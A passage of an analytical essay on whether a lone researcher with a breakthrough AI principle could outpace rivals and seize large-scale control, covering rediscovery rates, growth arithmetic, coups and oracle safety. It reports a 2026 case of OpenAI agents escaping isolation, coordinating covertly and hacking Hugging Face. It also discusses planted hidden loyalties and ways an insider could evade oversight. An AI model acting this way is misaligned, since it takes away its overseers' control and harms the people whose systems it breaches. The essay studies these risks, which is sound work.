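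In January 1970, Ellis proved in a secret paper that such a system could exist. His version needed huge tables, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls it thoroughly impractical in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. A useful version required a calculation that anyone could do but only the receiver could undo, and nobody at GCHQ found one for more than three years.

In 1973 the agency hired Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician from Cambridge, whose recollections appear in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. A colleague told him about the problem soon after he arrived, and he solved it that evening.

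His solution uses prime numbers. In a small example of the now standard version, the receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and announces their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and transmit the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Working out the 7 requires the two primes. They are easy to find from 33, but if the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

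Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, looked for a flaw in this and instead found a second method in 1974, which lets two people agree on a secret key while others listen. GCHQ now had almost everything that secure internet shopping would later need.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and a key-exchange method much like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead was about six years for the idea, three and a half for Cocks's cipher and two for the key exchange. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an American government account, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, and GCHQ did not disclose it until 1997. GCHQ then began to release six papers dating from 1970 to 1987. Times Higher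 Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

GCHQ gained very little from being first. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency wasn't sure the method was safe and so hesitated to use it. Schneier thinks the British found the mathematics but never understood its significance. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* says GCHQ kept the method secret partly to hide how closely it worked with its American counterpart. The three MIT researchers patented their cipher and started a company, which another firm bought in 1996 for about $200 million. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before his work became public.

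Like a general principle of intelligence, Cocks's cipher was compact enough for one person to find in an evening. Outsiders still took three and a half years to match it, in a field where few people outside governments were working. Other discoveries may have stayed secret for longer and never been declassified. GCHQ gained little from the cipher, but that doesn't tell us much about what the lone researcher could gain. Public-key ciphers are most valuable when millions of strangers use them, so a secret one is nearly useless, whereas an AI system can be useful to a single owner.

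### A model of rediscovery

In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (2011), the computer scientist Ken Regan proposed a simple model of rediscovery to explain why two people sometimes prove a theorem within months of each other after decades of failed attempts. His model treats proofs as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random but at a steady average rate, and one event doesn't make the next more or less likely.

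Suppose that rivals would find the principle r times a year on average. In a very short period of length h, the chance that none of them finds it is about 1 − r × h. Multiplying these chances for all the short periods in t years gives

P(no rival finds it within t years) = e^(−r × t)

where e is about 2.718. The average wait for a rival is 1/r years.

| Rate per year | Average wait | No rival after four months | After a year | After two years |
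|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ten years | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5 | two years | 85% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | six months | 51% | 14% | 2% |

The top row is close to the review's trial figure of 10% a year for important discoveries. The bottom row is nearer to the pace at which AI companies now catch up with one another.

Regan estimated how often two people independently prove the same theorem from how long problems had stayed open. Five famous problems in mathematics and computer science had taken about 27 years to solve on average, which he rounded to 25. If a second proof within a year counts as independent, about one prominent theorem in 25 should have two discoverers. His co-author thought such coincidences were more common than that in the fields he knew best.

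For intelligence, this method suggests a rate of about one discovery in 70 years, since researchers have worked on AI under that name since 1956. At that rate, a lone researcher would have a 99% chance of no rival within a year. But there is no reason to expect the rate to have stayed the same, because the ten or so people at the first AI workshop had computers far weaker than a modern phone, while thousands now work on the subject with enormous data centres.

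Several readers of the blog post made a similar objection. The mathematician Tim Gowers pointed out that a hopeless problem often becomes reasonable because somebody has found a new tool. Another reader gave an example from knot theory. In the autumn of 1984, four groups sent announcements of the same new formula for telling knots apart to the same journal within a few days. Someone could have found the formula in the 1960s, but recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all four groups. The rate of discovery had been close to zero for twenty years and then suddenly became very high.

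The first discovery suggests that rivals may be close behind. If the expected rate of discovery had been 2 a year for the past five years, the chance that nobody would have found the principle yet would be e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. So if someone finds it next year, either the rate was low all along or something has recently made the problem easier, probably for rivals as well.

The lone researcher also starts losing her lead before her system works, because rivals can find the idea while she is still building. Let s be the time she needs to build it and b the time a rival needs. As long as the total in the brackets is positive, the chance that she is still alone t years after her system first works is

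e^(−r × (t + s − b))

If the researcher needs two years to develop the idea and a well-equipped company needs six months, a company that has the idea eighteen months after her can finish at the same time. If such companies have the idea once every ten years on average, there is an 83% chance that no one else will have finished four months after she does. If they have it twice a year, the chance is about 3%.

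Using the system openly can raise the rate partway through the year. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a year while she works in secret, then jumps to 2 when she begins to do things that nobody can explain. If she has a working system for eight months before the jump, and rivals take as long to build theirs as she did, she has a 48% chance of still being the only one with a working system at the end of the year. With a full year of secrecy, the chance would have been 90%.

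### Why the simplest principle isn't the best one for her

A simple principle helps a lone researcher, but it helps everyone else too. To see how the two effects combine, let R be the rate at which anybody at all finds it, and suppose that lone researchers account for 5% of the attempts, as in the earlier made-up example. The chance that a lone researcher finds it first within the next ten years, and that nobody at a company finds it in the year after that, is

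0.05 × (1 − e^(−10 × R)) × e^(−0.95 × R)

The middle factor is the chance that somebody finds the principle within ten years. For simplicity, this leaves out building times and the other lone researchers.

| Average wait for anyone to find it | A lone researcher is first, within ten years | No company finds it in the next year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 91% | 2.9% |
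| 4 years | 4.6% | 79% | 3.6% |
| 1 year | 5.0% | 39% | 1.9% |
| 6 months | 5.0% | 15% | 0.7% |

The researcher's chances are best in the middle of the table, where the principle is moderately hard to find. Probably nobody finds it within the decade if it is very hard. If it is very easy, her chance of being first barely rises, because companies benefit just as much, and she loses most of her lead.

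A simple idea is also easier to steal or give away, because one person can explain it to another in conversation. More intricate knowledge can be hard to pass on. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. They all needed contact with people who had already built one, because much of the skill wasn't written down. If the principle needs hundreds of delicate settings to work, a rival who sees the central formula could still be far behind.

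### Lags between AI developers

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The company said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. It published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. But it gave few details of the method and showed users only summaries of the reasoning.

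The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar ability to o1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's release. Its researchers gave a language model mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, then adjusted the model's weights to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a model trained in much the same way. Both companies had learned from OpenAI's graphs and public demonstrations that the approach worked. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so copying may also have helped.

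DeepSeek published its method and its weights. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. Once published, a simple method spreads almost immediately, at least on a small scale.

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Leads on individual tests can be much shorter, such as Land's nine days at the top of ARC-AGI-2.

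If rivals took four months on average to rediscover an idea, the Poisson rate would be 3 a year, and a researcher who kept the idea secret would have only a 5% chance of still being the only one to have it after a year. But these lags measure how long one model takes to match another's performance, usually counted from the earlier model's release. The idea behind that model may be much older.

For example, in November 2023 Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which had solved some school mathematics problems. According to later reports, this was an early version of the work that led to o1. If those reports are right, OpenAI had some form of the idea at least fourteen months before R1 came out, more than three times the lag between the releases of o1 and R1.

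A lag in performance can also be shorter or longer than the time the secret lasts. A rival can use more compute, better data or distillation to match a model without ever learning its most important trick. Or a rival may learn the trick within a week but need a year to get enough chips. The companies in these comparisons also build similar models, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of engineers. If the principle were quite different from anything they use, they might take much longer to recognize it, though perhaps not much longer to build a system that uses it once they did.

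### Whether secrecy at the large companies lengthens leads

The leading companies publish less than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, and gave competition as one of its reasons. Google and Anthropic had comparable models within about a year. OpenAI was similarly secretive about o1, and its rivals caught up faster than they had with GPT-4.

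Secrecy may still have slowed rivals, since nobody knows how quickly they would have caught up if OpenAI had published everything. The Berkeley group took only a few days, which suggests that rivals would have been faster. But secrecy has limits, because employees change companies and customers use the products. At a large company, it probably adds months to a lead in most cases, and could add more if the company also keeps the finished model to itself.

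A lone researcher gains little from this trend toward secrecy, since she would have kept quiet anyway. It also makes it harder to judge whether she is ahead, since a company may have found the same principle a year earlier and said nothing. When Diffie and Hellman published their work on public-key cryptography in 1976, they didn't know that researchers at Britain's GCHQ had already discovered it in secret.

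### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether competing AI projects would benefit much from one another's progress. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the leader gets ahead of the rest. Leaks narrow the gap, and shared standards narrow it further, because people who build things the same way can make better use of what leaks. He thought this was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others.

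Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added that the gap widens when competitors build very different systems, because their results vary more, and when they think they are racing for the ultimate prize, because they share less. He thought Engelbart was far more likely to share the computer mouse with other scientists than AI projects with different values were to cooperate with each other.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's reasoning in more detail. He had seen so many different designs at AGI conferences that he could hardly imagine moving learned content from one to another. He thought even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple and store it in effectively different languages. He expected improvements to a system's code to stay with that system for similar reasons. Hanson replied that new technologies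 usually start out in a wide variety of forms and then converge on one, after which companies have good reason to follow common standards.

The review judges Hanson the clear winner. Most AI developers now use transformers, and a better transformer helps with speech and pictures as well as text. Engineers can also average the weights of two models with a common origin and get a sensible mixture of both. People exchange content and methods all the time, whereas the two men had imagined AIs trading them with each other.

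Yudkowsky's argument depended on AI projects having incompatible designs, and a researcher with a new principle would make designs incompatible again. Companies couldn't simply load her weights into their transformers, so her system's learned content would be much less useful to them than another company's. But they could write their own program from the principle and train it on their own data, with far more chips than she has. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that more than one competitor can use a good design, whereas a single AI might seize poorly defended computers and keep other AIs out of them.

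## Whether a lead could become control of large-scale outcomes

The United States was the world's richest country and, from August 1945 to August 1949, the only one with atomic bombs, but it could not control who governed Poland. In those four years, communist governments took over most of eastern Europe, and Soviet troops closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Americans had only about a dozen bombs by the middle of 1947, and President Truman did not want to use another.

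The lone researcher would probably have a shorter lead, and she wouldn't have a country.

### Grades of control

Control comes in degrees, and each one needs different things.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Influence on one market or institution | money, or information that others lack |
| Control of one organization | ownership or the top job, and staff who follow orders |
| Power to make a state change a policy | a threat that the state believes and can't remove |
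| Control of a state | soldiers, police and officials who obey, or machines that can replace them |
| Decisive strategic advantage | the means to overcome every other state and stop rivals from building an equal system |

The investor George Soros reached the lowest grade in September 1992, when he bet about $10 billion against the pound. He made roughly a billion dollars when Britain left the European exchange-rate system. He may have hastened the exit, but many others were also selling pounds, and he had no say in what Britain did next. A researcher whose system predicted markets well could probably match him.

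Only the last three rows describe control of large-scale outcomes, and each kind is hard to achieve in secret. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, and a government that receives one will look for the sender. Running a state takes the obedience of many thousands of people. For a decisive strategic advantage, she would also have to deal with weapons designed to survive a surprise attack. Britain, for example, has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times since 1969.

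### A week's head start

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Karnofsky imagined in June 2011 that he had just switched on his program. He wrote that he would feel fairly confident of being at least a week ahead of everyone else, and that this would be plenty of time to make his advantage insurmountable. He was thinking of superweapons and other inventions that the program's owner could use to take control of the world, including anyone else trying to build an AGI. He gave no timetable. His claim needs several premises, most of which appear in the emails.

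The program has to be useful at once, without improving itself first. Karnofsky thought it might easily be able to design weapons and cure diseases but not to improve its own method of prediction. He argued that evolution had developed the human method through millions of years of trial and error, which the program couldn't repeat. Tallinn answered that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes, so there were probably many easy improvements left. Their dispute matters little here, because if Tallinn was right, the owner could also use the week to have the program improve itself. But the program must already be far better than human experts on the first day, because a system only as good as they are would not produce a superweapon in a week.

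Existing data must also be enough to work out the plan. In Karnofsky's sketch, the data are fixed, and the program never runs an experiment. But weapons designers have often needed new measurements. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the bomb they were designing, and they had to switch to a different design. Karnofsky also conceded that it may be impossible to predict human actions very precisely, since people can't do this even for an insect. This is a serious limitation, because a plan to take over the world depends on how generals, ministers and rival programmers respond.

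The owner then needs people or machines to carry out the plan within days, because the program only reports. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, explained in a few pages how a small lump of one kind of uranium could destroy a city. The Allies took more than five years to make a bomb. Over 90% of the American project's money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, rather than on developing the weapon.

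Even a very fast scientific revolution might not shorten such work to a week. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual speed, a three-year bomb project would still take about three and a half months. That acceleration would also come from huge numbers of AI systems throughout the world, but a lone researcher would have only her own.

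Finally, the owner would gain control only if nobody could stop them. Karnofsky considered it very unlikely that several reckless people would have such programs at the same time, so he thought the first one would probably win. But a well-meaning company could also resist. If it got its own program working eight days later, it could ask the program how to stop the first owner, and the company would have the police on its side.

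Karnofsky's claim is most plausible for power that requires no factories or experiments, such as knowing how to break into other people's computers, because a week is very short for gaining any other kind.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks this scenario gets the scale wrong. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a book passage in which he describes what would have to happen. A small team with resources that are tiny by world standards finds a big improvement in its AI's design, which quickly leads to others. The AI then becomes better than everyone else combined at innovation, stealing resources, or some mixture of the two, although the rest of the world is also innovating and guarding against theft. Within days or months, it controls more than the entire world economy. Hanson said this sounded "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book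 plot".

Hanson then listed fifteen objections in a single paragraph, some of them about how useful intelligence is. He argued that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that a few geniuses don't account for most research progress, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is right, a brilliant machine would help its owner much less than the scenario requires. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were weaker than his confident wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson's claim that high-level design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research also looks weaker now that the transformer has made language models so much more efficient.

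In 2008, in a debate he and Yudkowsky later published, Hanson had raised the same doubt by imagining a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of brains. If an idea honestly looked much bigger than farming, he saw no reason why its effect shouldn't be at least as big as farming's.

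Hanson also pointed out that firms need inputs from one another, so a winner's suppliers share in its gains. A researcher who rents chips and buys electricity would make her suppliers richer as her project grew, and any of them could refuse to serve her.

However, people have sometimes taken control of far more than they could ever have produced. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa, who ruled an Inca empire of perhaps ten million people. But a civil war and probably smallpox had already weakened the Incas, tens of thousands of local people fought on the Spanish side, and ships brought reinforcements. Even so, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. So a small group can sometimes take over existing institutions, but it needs allies and usually a lot of time.

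### Twenty doublings

A simple calculation shows how fast a small project would have to grow to do it the way Hanson describes. Let c be the project's capability at the start, W that of the rest of the world, and T the time until others catch up. Then

number of doublings n = log₂( W / c )

longest doubling time d = T / n

If the project starts with a millionth of the rest of the world's capability, it needs about 20 doublings to match it, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If others catch up in four months, roughly the lag between the best closed AI models and open ones, the project must double its capability about every six days. If they need a year, it must double about every 18 days.

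A millionth overestimates a lone researcher's starting share. The world economy produces somewhat more than $110 trillion a year, and a millionth of that is about $110 million. If she has $2.1 million, the price of the training run in the earlier example, she needs about 26 doublings to match world output, which means one about every five days to get there in four months. The starting point makes relatively little difference, since starting with a thousandth as much money adds only about ten doublings.

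These rates are extraordinary by economic standards. In a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, Open Philanthropy called growth of 30% a year wholly unprecedented. An economy growing at that rate would double in about two years and eight months, roughly 160 times as long as six days. Software is a fairer comparison, since a program can copy itself in minutes if it has somewhere to run.

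The calculation assumes that the rest of the world stands still. If its capability doubles every w days, the project needs a shorter doubling time:

1/d = n/T + 1/w

| Rest of the world | Doubling time needed if others catch up in four months | If they need a year |
|---|---|---|
| stands still | 6.1 days | 18 days |
| doubles every 30 years | 6.1 days | 18 days |
| grows 25-fold a year | 5.7 days | 15 days |
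| doubles every month | 5.1 days | 11 days |

The second row is the usual growth rate of national economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure in the third row for the research that AI systems could do if current trends continue. Growth elsewhere changes the answer only slightly because the project has to grow so fast anyway. The formula leaves out the possibility that the rest of the world attacks the project or cuts off its supplies, which would matter much more.

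Growth can also speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes two weeks, the twentieth takes less than two days. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers how such growth might let a leading country end up with more than 99% of world output. He thinks it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible". His argument doesn't transfer easily to a lone researcher, because if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, it favours whoever is already biggest. A project with a millionth of the world's resources would then fall further behind unless its method was enormously better.

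The most doubtful assumption is that capability is a single quantity. Writing skill, money and military equipment can't be added into one number, and a project might need to be ahead in only one field. If the world devotes a thousandth of its total effort to that field, ten doublings are enough, and over four months each can take 12 days. But most plans need several things together. If one of them is a factory whose output doubles every six months, its output will rise by only about 60% in those four months, however quickly the software improves.

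She may also be more concerned about one company that has rediscovered her principle than about the whole world. Suppose the company starts four months after her, with a thousand times the resources she started with, and then grows at the same rate as she does. To be ahead on the day it starts, she must have grown a thousandfold by then, so she again needs to double every 12 days. If she has been doubling once a month, she has only 16 times her starting resources, and the company has more than 60 times as much as she does.

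### Ways around the bottlenecks

The number of factories doesn't double every 12 days, so any fast route to power has to rely on things that already exist. The researcher could rent computers, take over other people's, or persuade people to do the physical work. Copying the system is the simplest route because, once one system can do useful work, a thousand copies can do a thousand times as much.

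She would have to pay for the chips to run each copy, though. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, one copy needs two and a half H100s, which cost $7.50 an hour at the earlier price. A thousand copies would cost about $66 million a year. If each copy earned $30 an hour writing software, an hour's earnings would pay to run four copies for an hour, so on paper the number of copies could grow enormously within a day. But customers often take thirty days to pay, banks want to know who owns an account, and she would need to find enough work for the copies. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card is enough, the chips would cost far less, but she would still have to wait to be paid.

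Financial markets pay faster, but they are also competitive. The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, one of the best long records in the business. At that rate, money doubles about every 16 months. The firm limited the size of the fund because bigger trades would have moved prices against it. A researcher with a much better predictor could beat that record but would face the same limit on size, and regulators would eventually ask how the researcher was predicting prices so well.

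Persuasion could replace some of the money. People might work for a cause, or for an employer they had never met, without knowing what they were helping to build. A system could also talk to thousands of people at once and tailor its arguments to each. But if each conversation needed a full copy of the system, ten thousand simultaneous conversations would cost $75,000 an hour. People also tell each other what they have heard, and they take days or months to act. But the higher grades of control need many people to obey knowingly, including some who are armed.

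Taking over other people's computers would save even more money, but it is a crime and the owners may notice. Every way of avoiding slow physical production seems to make the researcher depend more on money or on not being caught.

### The Hugging Face breach

An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of how soon people notice covert action by AI agents. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, announced that someone had broken into its systems. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, days of speculation about an external AI agent followed. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

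The trouble had started more than two months earlier, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task involving a file on the internet, which the agent could not access. While trying to get around this, the agent discovered that it could write files to a shared server. Other agents found the files and began using the server as a message board. On 26 May, some of them reached the internet through the server. By 4 July, they had caused so much traffic that the server broke down, and OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had been using.

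A week later, agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reported that the company had switched off the usual safeguards to see how far the agents could go, and that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were getting onto the internet, and the company accepted that it could have responded earlier.

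Two employees of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that cooperating let the agents pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

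Hugging Face went public five days after the attack began, and on 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. A project that doubled every six days would have grown less than threefold in those nine days. If people usually noticed and traced covert action this quickly, they would discover a lone researcher while her project was still very small.

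The way OpenAI found out makes this less reassuring. According to Willison, the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials after an internal investigation, and then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. A criminal would not have contacted Hugging Face, and a lone researcher has no colleagues who might notice odd traffic and look into it, so tracing an attack to her could take much longer.

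The breach is weak evidence about a much stronger system for other reasons too. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so their methods reveal little about what a system would do if secrecy were essential to its goal. A stronger system might also be better at anticipating what defenders look for. And the public hears only about intrusions that somebody has detected. Skilled humans have stayed hidden for far longer. Russian spies who tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds had access to American government networks for about nine months in 2020 before anyone noticed. A project that doubled every six days would have passed the rest of the world well within nine months.

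Defenders would also have AI systems, though probably weaker ones. Secrecy might let someone copy a state's files, but it helps only with such lower grades of control, because the state will notice when someone tries to give it orders.

### The outsider and the insider

An insider at a frontier AI developer is in a very different position from the lone researcher. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, notes that people who seize power have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would weaken that protection. The report focuses mainly on heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They might build systems that openly obey one person, build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keep the most powerful systems to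 themselves.

Only the last of these is easily open to an outsider. She would have the strongest system because nobody else knew how to make one. But she couldn't order an army to use it, and no ministry would buy AI from a stranger with no company. An insider, by contrast, could plant a hidden loyalty in a model that the government was already planning to install in thousands of offices.

| | Lone researcher | Insider at a frontier developer |
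|---|---|---|
| The system | must discover the principle and build it | already has one within reach |
| Compute | whatever she can rent | the company's, if he can use it unnoticed |
| Access to governments and armies | none at first | through the company's contracts |
| People who might notice early | few, perhaps none | colleagues, auditors and security staff |
| Protection if someone becomes suspicious | none | lawyers, political contacts and legitimate business as a cover |

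A lone researcher who rented a thousand H100s could run about 400 systems, if each needed as much compute as a mid-range estimate for the human brain. If Grok 4's training took a hundred days (a made-up figure), the computers used for it could run about 58,000. An insider who controlled those computers for a weekend would get more work done than the lone researcher could in three months.

Her great advantage is that nobody is watching her. An ordinary engineer at a frontier developer would have to get past logs, access controls and colleagues. The head of the company might be able to change those safeguards, which is why Davidson and his co-authors pay so much attention to leaders. They recommend checking models for hidden loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems among several parties. These measures would do little about a principle that someone discovered at home, except that shared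 access would give more people a strong system to defend themselves with.

If their systems were equally capable, the insider would have a better chance than the outsider of controlling a state, because he could work through institutions that people already obey. The outsider's system would have to be so much better that she could take control without those institutions. That may be possible if the principle is as powerful as Byrnes thinks, but it requires much more than having the best system.

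### Who would be in control

If a takeover succeeded, the researcher might not be the one in control. In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn used a classification from a book Bostrom was writing, in which an oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Tallinn argued that an owner could easily turn an oracle into either of the others by adding a short loop that repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next and carries out its answer.

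Karnofsky accepted that this was probably easy, but he didn't think a selfish owner would want to do it. He wrote that if he were greedy and had such a program, he would ask it for a plan to take over the world and look at the answer. He would be very unwilling to let it change itself beyond recognition and act on its own. He thought the program would be safe with someone who had good intentions and let other people check their power.

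Time pressure makes that restraint difficult. Tallinn pointed out that competing owners would try not to let their systems sit idle waiting for human instructions. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night and spends every waking minute approving steps, at five minutes each, can approve about 1,300 a week. The agents in the Hugging Face affair exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and reading them at ten seconds each would take one person more than eight days without sleep. A researcher with four months to outgrow the world would have to let the system make nearly all the decisions.

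She would also have few ways to check the system. A dictator with human helpers can have them watch one another, but a researcher who avoided helpers to protect her secret would have to use copies of the system to supervise it. If all the copies had the same fault, they might all fail to report it. Tallinn saw danger even in the cautious version, because an owner who tried to take over the world could accidentally destroy it through a bug or an ambiguous question.

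*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by a superintelligence and takeover by whoever controls it as separate dangers. For a lone researcher, the two are hard to separate. She could remain in charge of a system that advised her on investments, since she could check each trade and stop. But if she gained a decisive strategic advantage within months, the system would be running almost everything, and she would control it only as long as it kept doing what she wanted. She couldn't count on that unless she could predict what it would do.

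## How predictable the system's effects would be

Anyone who has read Bitcoin's program can work out how many coins will exist in 2040. But the inventor could not have predicted from the program that a coin would one day sell for more than $100,000, or that the computers producing the coins would use more electricity than many countries.

A system built from a general principle of intelligence would raise the same problem on a larger scale. We would have to predict separately what it can do, what it will do, and how its actions will affect the world. It might be able to design a virus but never do so, and its honest answer to a harmless question might start a run on a bank. Knowing the principle would help with some of these predictions more than others, and mainly the person who knows it would have that advantage.

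| | The inventor | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | can test it in private, and may have a theory of how its ability grows | find out when she uses it |
| What it will do | knows which limits she built in, but not everything it has learned | don't know her design or her aims |
| What happens in the world | knows her own plans, but not how others will respond | can't prepare for a system they haven't heard of |

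A system can be predictable to its owner and still be a complete surprise to everyone else. If the owner knows exactly what it will do, she can plan a takeover around it, so her ability to predict it doesn't make other people safer.

### Limits that come from the design

Engineers who understand a mechanism can limit what it does without foreseeing every use of it. The safety valve on a boiler opens at a set pressure, whoever is shovelling the coal. Karnofsky's program has a limit of this kind, because it only picks from a fixed list of actions. However strange its predictions are, the answer has to be an item on the list. If the list has N items, then

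information in the answer ≤ log₂ N bits

If the system picks one of 1,024 routes to the airport, its answer carries at most ten bits of information, and its owner can look at the route on a map before driving it.

The limit on how much information the answer can carry loosens as the program becomes more useful. If the list contains 10²⁰ plans, the answer can carry 66 bits. If it contains every possible page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, the answer can carry 24,000 bits, enough for a short computer program whose purpose the owner might not recognize. The designer can still prove that the answer will be a page of text, but not that it is safe to follow its recommendations.

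Karnofsky also argued from experience that nearly all software up to 2011 had worked like his program, making predictions and suggestions for people to examine. Such software acted in the world only if somebody connected it to something that could act, and people didn't do that until they were very confident it was safe. He thought it was up to others to explain why an AGI would have to be different.

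### Whether a program that only reports is safe

Tallinn's first worry was that a machine could do damage while calculating an answer. In his published conversation with Karnofsky, he gives the example of a machine that turns the whole planet into computer hardware to answer a question. He later suggested testing anyone who claims to have designed a safe oracle by asking what would keep it from doing damage while it worked on an extremely hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop. The oracle has powerful parts that work towards an answer, and it may understand physics better than its designers do.

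Karnofsky replied that a program has to estimate an action's consequences without performing it, or it couldn't compare several actions. People do this all the time. He pictured the prediction function as a formula, and computers already worked through complicated formulas without interfering in the world. Tallinn thought this assumed too much. They had agreed that the program was a full AGI, so he saw the prediction function as "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it.

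Karnofsky has the better argument if the function is just a formula. A language model computes each word through a fixed series of simple operations, and it doesn't take over more hardware when a question is harder. But the inventor might find that good predictions require a program that runs its own experiments or writes other programs. In that case the calculation would involve taking actions, and she would have to limit those actions too.

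Tallinn's second worry was that a short loop would turn an oracle into a system that acts. In his example, the loop repeatedly queries the oracle about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that sending data might not achieve as much as a well-funded person could, though he thought the machine would probably find a way. He also thought that connecting Google Maps to one's car wasn't easy and wouldn't tempt a reasonable person.

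People found it both easy and tempting to turn language models into agents. On 30 March 2023, sixteen days after the release of GPT-4, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly asked the model for the next step towards a goal and then tried to carry it out. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but it quickly became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Karnofsky's prediction that people would wait until they were very confident it was safe was wrong, at least for weak systems.

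An owner who never adds a loop still has to decide whether to trust the system's answers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of the 2013 meeting, includes an example from Yudkowsky. Someone asks an AI system for code to run a protein laboratory that will help cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains the beginnings of a small AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The system isn't hiding anything, but its explanation is too long for anyone to follow.

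Amodei thought people would catch this, because a world with an extra AI soon looks different from one without it, and the owner could ask the system to predict both. Yudkowsky answered that this check would fail if somebody had stopped the system from looking more than a year ahead, which people might do as a precaution against long-term plans. Amodei's check is a good one, but it takes time and patience, and a lone researcher racing to stay ahead would have little of either.

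### Knowing the algorithm but not what it has learned

The inventor knows how her system learns because she wrote the algorithm, but she may not know what it has learned. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky recalled helping Bostrom with a book chapter on the ethics of machines, which needed an example of how a bank's loan program could go wrong. He suggested a program that wasn't allowed to look at an applicant's race but learned to use something correlated with it. He had thought this far-fetched, but something very similar later happened.

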